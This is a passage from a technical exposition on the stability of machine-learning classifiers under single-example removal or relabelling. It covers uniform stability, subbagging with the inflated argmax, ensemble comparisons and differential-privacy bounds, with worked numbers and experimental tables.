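| Bank | 18,292 | 19 | 200 | – | 24 | 9 |
| Adult | 27,132 | 28 | 200 | – | 44 | 15 |

For about a fifth of the people examined in the Student and German Credit data, changing a single label could flip the prediction. On the four larger data sets, the true numbers may be higher than those in the table, because the method tried only a small fraction of the possible label changes. Its first attempt, which changed a single label, still flipped the prediction in 15 of the 800 test cases.

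Kim and colleagues fixed the random seed, so each result concerns one particular network. Relabelling suits fixed-seed experiments better than removal does, because it keeps the number and order of training examples the same. But changing a label alters an early step of training, and small early differences can grow until they flip unrelated predictions. Kim and colleagues didn't check how many predictions would flip with a new seed and the original labels, so we can't tell how many of the flips they found would persist on average over seeds.

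The guided and random searches changed labels under the same filters and had the same number of attempts, so chance flips should raise both counts. The guided search found about two to four times as many flips as the random one on most of the data sets, which suggests that many of its flips reflect real effects of those labels. In another test on the three smallest data sets, ranking by the least-squares weight alone found nearly as many flips as the combined ranking. A linear approximation therefore seems to capture much of how single labels affect these networks, which have only two hidden layers of at most 32 neurons each. Kim and colleagues also report flips for test cases far from the boundary, where random choice succeeded less often.

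In discussing related work, they cite Black and Fredrikson for research on leaving out "a single training instance near the decision boundary," but Black and Fredrikson removed randomly chosen examples.

In German Credit, about 7% of predictions flipped in at least one of Black and Fredrikson's 100 removals, while 21% flipped under at least one of Kim and colleagues' label changes. The difference agrees with the derivation, but the studies also used different networks, training sets, test cases and numbers of retrained models, which could also explain it. To compare removal with relabeling alone, someone would have to remove each example, put it back, relabel it, and compare the flips over many seeds.

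### Presence and correctness

Removing an example tests whether a prediction depends on that example being in the training data. This matters when a person asks a company to delete their record, or when an example shouldn't have been collected. Changing the label instead tests whether the prediction depends on the label being correct, which matters when annotators make mistakes or an attacker can tamper with labels.

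Ilyas, Park and colleagues point out that mislabelling training examples can flip a prediction that would survive the removal of any small group of examples. The mislabelled examples supply new evidence for the wrong class, and it may not matter much which examples are mislabelled. Therefore, if relabelling a small set of examples flips a prediction, that is weak evidence that the prediction relied on those particular examples.

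The difference also affects how someone could contest a decision. Yang and Yu describe an essay about a roller coaster that a human grader gave an A but a model graded lower. The prediction would have flipped if one training essay, which argued against removing offensive books and films from shelves, had been relabelled. Yang and Yu judge that this training essay also deserved an A. If they are right, the student can argue that the model's grade rests on a mistake. If the training essay's lower grade was correct, the relabelling set shows only that a false label could have given the student an A, which is no reason to change the grade.

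## Making predictions stable when any one example is removed

A developer can make flipped predictions rarer by training the model so that no single example changes its scores much, or by changing how scores become labels. For linear classifiers, a penalty on the parameters is enough to leave few predictions that removing one example could flip. Neural networks need methods that take more compute, such as averaging many models trained on different subsets of the data. Even then, some test points will be so close to the boundary that only changing the labelling rule can keep their predictions from flipping.

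### A limit on how far any score can move

A learning algorithm is uniformly stable at level β if changing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β, whatever the rest of the data. Huang and Vishnoi (2019) use this property in *Stable and Fair Classification* to find which predictions can flip. Suppose a change of β in the loss corresponds to a change of at most τβ in the score f(x). A test point with |f(x)| above τβ then keeps its class, because its score can't reach zero. Only test points with scores within τβ of zero can flip, so the share that flip is at most the share in that range.

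To keep the band narrow, Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty λ‖f‖² to the average training loss. For a linear classifier, ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector. With n training examples, the changed example's loss has a weight of 1/n in the average, so the penalty keeps the retrained parameters close to the original ones, as in *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification*. A test point's score then changes by at most the length of the change in the weight vector times the length of the point's feature vector.

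In logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, removing one training example changes any score by at most 1/(λn). With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 training examples, this limit is 0.01, so only predicted probabilities between 49.75% and 50.25% can flip to the other class.

The theorem covers replacing one example with another. If we remove the example instead, and keep the balance between loss and penalty fixed, the same argument gives a limit half as large, 1/(2λn). Unlike the bound in that paper, this limit doesn't depend on the trained model or on which example we remove, so we can calculate it before collecting any data. But because it is the same for a safely classified example as for one the model fits poorly, most removals will change the scores by much less than the limit.

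A stronger penalty doesn't always reduce flips, because it shrinks the scores as well as the shifts. When the penalty is very strong, both shrink in proportion to 1/λ, so the band contains as many test points as before. Huang and Vishnoi saw something like this in experiments with US census data on 45,222 people. They added the penalty to three algorithms that aim for similar rates of positive predictions across groups, trained each on 50 random training sets, and counted the test predictions that differed between pairs of models. For one algorithm, with sex as the protected attribute, the average count fell from 70 (about 0.8% of the test set) without the penalty to 25 (about 0.3%) with λ = 0.02. But the count didn't fall steadily as λ rose, and they judged λ = 0.03 better than 0.05 for this algorithm.

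Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The test was harder than removing one example, since any two of the training sets differed in about a quarter of their examples. The proof requires a convex loss and a linear or kernel classifier, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

### Why stable scores do not give stable labels

Any shift in the scores, however small, can flip predictions that are close enough to the boundary. Most classifiers choose the class with the highest probability, a rule called argmax, so their output jumps from one label to another at the boundary. Making the scores more stable narrows the band of vulnerable test points but can't eliminate it unless the classifier predicts the same class for every input.

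Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, therefore let a classifier return a set of labels. It normally returns one label, but it can return "shirt or coat" for a photograph when the two are nearly tied. They say that a classifier has selection stability δ if, for every training set of size n and every test point,

(number of single removals after which the new set shares no label with the original set) / n ≤ δ

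For a classifier that always returns one label, this is the share of removals that flip the prediction. A classifier that returns every label for every input would have perfect selection stability but be useless, so the aim is also to keep the label sets small. To do this, Soloff and colleagues first stabilise the probabilities and then replace argmax.

### Subbagging

Subbagging trains many models, each on a random subset of m of the n training examples, and averages their predicted probabilities. Each example is missing from some subsets, so removing it from the data doesn't change the models trained on them.

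That alone would reduce an example's influence only by a constant factor. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a much stronger result for the average removal. Let p = m/n be the chance that a subset includes a given example, and let L be the number of classes. If we average over all possible subsets, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Removing example i leaves the average over the subsets that don't contain it. The predicted probabilities therefore shift a lot only if the models' outputs depend strongly on whether i was in the subset.
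2. Outputs that are probabilities can vary only so much between subsets. Their total variance is at most 1 − 1/L.
3. Whether one example is in a random subset tells us almost nothing about whether another is, so the n examples have to share this limited variance. The average squared shift is at most (1 − 1/L)/(n − 1) × p/(1 − p).
4. If a share δ of the removals shifted the probabilities by a distance of ε or more, the average squared shift would be at least δε². Combining this with step 3 limits δ.

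Although one training example can dominate the models, thousands can't all do so at once. This holds for any learning algorithm and any data, even when test points are chosen to make predictions unstable.

The average-case guarantee from Soloff and colleagues does not protect against the most influential example. Suppose every model predicts "shirt" with certainty if example i was in its subset and "coat" if it wasn't. If each subset contains half the training examples, the average prediction is 50% for each label. Removing i changes it to 100% "coat". Worst-case stability would have to hold for this example too, which Soloff and colleagues consider too strict a requirement for many purposes. But the worst case is the relevant one for a person who wants to know whether any single stranger's record could change her result.

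### The inflated argmax

The second stage replaces argmax with the inflated argmax, which is less sensitive near ties. A label wins clearly if its probability is at least ε/√2 above every other label's. The inflated argmax returns every label that could win clearly if we moved the probability vector a distance of less than ε. The returned set always includes the most probable label.

With two classes, this means returning both labels when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2. For a tolerance of ε = 0.05, that threshold is about 3.5 percentage points, so the classifier returns both labels when the probability of one is between 48.2% and 51.8%. If removing an example lowers the probability of "shirt" from 52% to 49%, the output changes from "shirt" to "shirt or coat", and both outputs still include "shirt".

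Two output sets always overlap when the probability vector moves by less than ε. Suppose they didn't, with "shirt" the most probable label before the removal and "coat" the most probable afterwards. The first set excludes "coat", so "coat" was at least ε/√2 behind "shirt". The second excludes "shirt", so "shirt" is now at least ε/√2 behind "coat". The gap between them has therefore changed by at least √2ε, which requires the vector to move by at least ε.

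The same argument works for any number of classes if we return every label whose probability is within ε/√2 of the highest. With more than two classes, the inflated argmax is more complicated than this rule, but its sets are never larger. In a simulation with 100 classes, its sets were less than half as large on average. Soloff and colleagues also prove that no rule with the same protection returns a single label more often, as long as the rule treats all classes alike and always includes the most probable one.

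We could use such a rule for penalized logistic regression without subbagging. If removing any one example shifts a score by at most 0.005, a classifier that returns both labels whenever |f(x)| is at most 0.0025 will always have at least one label in common between its predictions before and after the removal. Neural networks have no comparable limit on how much a removal can shift their scores, which is why the general method needs subbagging.

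### The guarantee in numbers

Together, the two stages give the main theorem. Subbagging ensures that all but a share δ of the removals move the probabilities by less than ε, and the inflated argmax ensures that a move of less than ε leaves a label in common. The combined classifier therefore has selection stability

δ = (1/ε²) × (1 − 1/L)/(n − 1) × p/(1 − p)

With 60,000 training examples, 10 classes, half-size subsets and a tolerance of 0.05, the three factors are 400, 0.9/59,999 and 1, so δ is about 0.006. For any test point, at most 360 of the 60,000 possible removals could produce a set of predicted labels that shares no label with the original set.

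Halving the tolerance makes the limit four times as large. Training each model on a tenth of the data instead of half divides the limit by nine, though the individual models will usually be less accurate. The number of classes, L, has little effect on the limit, since 1 − 1/L is always between 0.5 and 1.

But this guarantee assumes an average over every possible subset, which nobody can compute. For an average over B random subsets, Soloff and colleagues add a term to the formula:

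δ = (1/ε²) × (1 − 1/L) × [p/((n − 1)(1 − p)) + 16e²/B]

With B = 1,000, as in the experiment, the formula gives a δ of about 43. A share can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. It would take more than 42,000 models to get the limit below 1, and about 7 million to get it down to 0.012. The limit is probably far from tight, but evidence of protection in practice has to come from experiments rather than the theorem.

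### A test on images of clothing

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained a small convolutional network with and without subbagging on 1,000 half-size subsets, and set the tolerance to 0.05. For each version, they compared the full-data model's output with the outputs of 500 models, each retrained without a different training image. A test image's instability is the share of those 500 models whose output had no label in common with the full-data model's output.

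| Model | Labelling rule | Correct single label | Average set size | Worst instability of any test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One network | Inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 1.000 |
| Subbagged | Argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Subbagged | Inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0.000 |

Subbagging alone made high instability much rarer but hardly improved the worst case. The inflated argmax alone helped very little, because removing an example often moved a single network's probabilities by more than the tolerance. With both, none of the 5 million comparisons produced sets with nothing in common. (For any one image, zero failures in 500 is still compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6%, roughly the same as the theoretical limit.)

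An instability of 1.000 means that the full-data model predicted a different label for the test image than all 500 retrained models did, though the retrained models might well match each other. It doesn't mean that 500 different training images each had a decisive influence on the test image. Networks can give different predictions even when trained on the same data, so the full-data model may have been the outlier. If nearly every training run labels an image "shirt" but the full-data run happened to label it "coat", almost any removal will seem to flip the prediction.

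The added stability came with little loss of accuracy. The inflated argmax returned more than one label for at most 1.8% of the images, and the complete method still gave a correct single label more often than one network with argmax. Another common rule, which adds labels until their probabilities total at least 80%, returned an average of 1.356 labels per image with subbagging and gave a correct single label for only 70% of the images. Some other rules scored better on a measure that gives more credit for cautious predictions.

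The larger drawback is the amount of computation. Training all the models took four hours on ten processors, but the network was tiny by current standards, and training a large one 1,000 times is rarely practical. The models can be trained in parallel, and each subset can be much smaller than half the data if some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

A set of labels may also be of little use to someone who needs a single decision. A bank can't both approve and reject an application, so it would need some other procedure for applicants near the boundary, such as a review by a loan officer. If it chooses the more probable label instead, it is using argmax again and loses the stability that the set provided.

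Later work applies the same idea to model selection and ranking. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) uses it to choose between candidate models, and reports that picking the model selected most often across the subsets brings only limited gains in stability. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) extends it to choosing the top k items of a ranking, where the relevant near tie is between the last item included and the first left out.

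### When subbagging makes a classifier less stable

Subbagging can increase the number of flips if the original classifier was already stable. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) compared classifiers that predict which of five broad causes led to a person's death, based on an interview with relatives. They trained on 6,115 deaths and tested on 1,726 from Dar es Salaam. They used 500 half-size subsets for subbagging and 500 single removals to measure instability. The table shows the mean instability over the test set, with the highest for any test case in brackets.

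| Classifier | Original | Subbagged | Subbagged with inflated argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.155 (0.986) | 0.011 (0.908) | 0.000 (0.022) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.159 (1.000) | 0.003 (0.826) | 0.000 (0.000) |
| Decision tree | 0.002 (0.158) | 0.013 (0.914) | 0.000 (0.190) |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 (0.210) | 0.005 (0.720) | 0.000 (0.285) |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.000 (0.284) | 0.019 (0.976) | 0.000 (0.028) |

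Subbagging reduced mean instability by more than 90% for the neural network and the boosted trees, but increased it for the other three models. Removing one training example changed about 0.2% of the decision tree's predictions without subbagging and 1.3% with it.

The instability comes from chance variation in the choice of subsets. Edelhertz and colleagues repeated the comparison for another stable classifier, drawing new subsets from the same data without removing any examples, and the instability was almost the same. Each subset leaves out half the data, a far larger change than removing one example, so the individual models differ considerably even if the original algorithm barely responds to a single removal. Averaging 500 models doesn't cancel these differences completely. If the predicted probability of a class varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of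 500 models has a standard error of about 0.009, which is enough to flip a prediction that is almost exactly tied.

Adding subsets helps only slowly, since five times as many would reduce that standard error to 0.004, and some test points will be closer to the boundary than that. For the classifier in this comparison, the worst instability was 0.980 with 500 subsets and 0.985 with 2,500. The inflated argmax addresses the problem with less computation, because variation of about one percentage point rarely changes a prediction from one clear winner to another. For the decision tree and logistic regression, however, the worst case was still slightly less stable with both methods than with neither.

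Whether subbagging is worthwhile also depends on how much the data might change. Edelhertz and colleagues retrained the decision tree on bootstrap samples, which are the same size as the original data set but drawn with replacement, so each omits about 37% of the original examples. Subbagging reduced the tree's mean instability from 0.317 to 0.125. A developer who expects to collect new data might therefore accept slightly more flips from single removals to get far fewer from larger changes. For linear discriminant analysis, another stable classifier, subbagging made almost no difference under these larger changes.

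The effect on accuracy varied too. Subbagging raised the boosted trees' accuracy from 54.2% to 56.8% but lowered the decision tree's from 56.8% to 54.7%. Adding the inflated argmax reduced the boosted trees' share of single, correct labels to 50.5%, because about 15% of cases, or slightly fewer, now received more than one label.

### How to score overlapping sets

The near-perfect results for the inflated argmax depend partly on counting any overlap as agreement. Edelhertz and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the instability between two sets of labels:

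| Change in output | Disjoint score | Overlap score | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {cancer} to {infection} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {cancer} to {cancer, infection} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {cancer, infection} to {infection, injury} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The definition of selection stability uses the disjoint score. The overlap score is 1 minus the ratio of the number of shared labels to the size of the smaller set. The Jaccard score is 1 minus the ratio of the number of shared labels to the number of distinct labels across both sets.

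For the neural network with both methods, the mean instability was 0.000 by the first two scores but 0.012 by the Jaccard score, which is no better than the 0.011 for subbagging with ordinary argmax. The worst case improved, though, from 0.908 to 0.493.

This happens because the inflated argmax replaces the boundary between two classes with two new ones, one between "cancer" and "cancer or infection" and another between "cancer or infection" and "infection". Test points near the new boundaries can still get a different output after a removal. Whether this matters depends on how people use the output. If the researcher only wants to avoid contradictory conclusions, the disjoint score is enough. If every double label requires a doctor to review the case, a change from one label to two creates extra work, and the Jaccard score is more relevant. Edelhertz and colleagues usually recommend the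 overlap score and suggest tracking the size of the sets separately.

### Training data without boundary examples

Edelhertz and colleagues also created a data set with few training examples near the boundary. They generated artificial data with two classes and 15 features, fitted a logistic regression, and discarded every training example with a predicted probability between 30% and 70%, which left 204. They then added 500 random points to the test set and labeled them using the same logistic regression.

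They then used an algorithm that lists every decision tree whose performance is close to the best possible, known as the Rashomon set. It found 6,573 trees, which gave 1,373 different patterns of predictions on the test set. The trees performed almost equally well on the training data, although they drew the boundary in different places.

This supports the idea that examples near a boundary help determine its position, but the experiment removed them as a group, so it doesn't show that removing any one of them would have had much effect. Edelhertz and colleagues also don't report how many patterns there were before they discarded the boundary examples, and the 500 extra test points gave the trees more opportunities to disagree. On a real data set about home-equity loans, with 7,844 training examples, 5,497 near-optimal trees produced only 347 patterns. That difference is suggestive, but the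 two data sets differ in many other ways.

When the boundary region was nearly empty, removing 25 random training examples changed 27.5% of the best tree's predictions on average. Subbagging reduced this to 3.3% and raised accuracy from 78% to 97.5%.

Edelhertz and colleagues also tried combining the near-optimal trees. They grouped trees with similar predictions, so that near-copies couldn't dominate the vote, and took a majority vote. This reduced the mean instability to 8.0%. It was less effective than subbagging on average but better in the worst case, where it reduced the instability from 0.96 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 for subbagging. On the loan data, where they removed 1,000 examples at a time, both methods reduced the mean instability from 0.041 to 0.005. The trees were already so stable under single removals that there was nothing to gain.

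Unlike in subbagging, every tree in the vote takes account of all the data. Removing an example can only add trees to the near-optimal collection or drop them from it, and most stay in. So far, researchers can list such collections efficiently for only a few types of model, and the computation grows quickly with the number of features.

### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It does this by adding randomness to training. A learning algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one example and any set of possible results,

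P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two data sets exchanged. (The letters are the usual ones for privacy, but the quantities are unrelated to the tolerance and selection stability above.) Smaller values mean stronger privacy.

A predicted class is one such result. Black and Fredrikson use this to bound leave-one-out unfairness, the largest change in the probability of a person's predicted class that a single removal can cause. Subtracting P(result without it) from both sides leaves (e^ε − 1) × P(result without it) + δ on the right, and a probability is at most 1, so

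leave-one-out unfairness ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

We can get a tighter limit by also applying the definition to the opposite result. If δ is negligible, the probability can change by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| ε | Black and Fredrikson's bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 24.5% |
| 1 | no limit | 46.2% |
| 3 | no limit | 90.5% |

These limits cover every person and every removal, including the most influential example, so they are stronger in that respect than the guarantee for subbagging. They also require no assumptions about the data. But they are loose unless ε is small, and a small ε requires a lot of noise.

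Differential privacy is also stricter than stable predictions require. It limits how much the model can change on every input, even those that never occur in practice, because an attacker could use them to extract information. Black and Fredrikson point out that a deterministic algorithm can have no leave-one-out unfairness and still not be differentially private. An example is a nearest-neighbour classifier whose boundary moves only through regions where no inputs occur.

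The bound limits changes in probability, averaged over the added randomness. It doesn't limit how often two particular models disagree, and the noise can make disagreement much more common. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, analyse a simple method that trains a logistic regression normally and then adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. The standard deviation of the noise is

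C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where C is the furthest that changing one example can move the parameters.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.01 and 10,000 training examples, C is at most 0.01. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.097, nearly ten times the largest shift that changing one example can cause. Without noise, changing one training example can't flip the prediction for a test point with a score of 0.1 and a feature vector of length 1, because the score can move by at most 0.01. With noise, about 85% of models classify that point as positive, so two models trained on exactly the same data disagree about 26% of the time. Changing one example moves the 85% by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, so the prediction depends much more on the random noise than on any one person's record.

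Kulynych and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with two widely used private training methods, on one artificial data set and five real ones from finance, healthcare and image classification. Stronger privacy always meant more disagreement between models trained on the same data. With the simple method above and feature vectors of equal length, test points near the boundary are the most affected. But in the experiments, some confident predictions also varied a great deal, and average disagreement differed between demographic groups.

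Private training often reduces accuracy as well. Kulynych and colleagues recommend that developers retrain many times to measure the disagreement between the resulting models before they use a private model for decisions about individuals. The number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people to check, so measuring disagreement for a whole population takes only moderately more training than for a few people.
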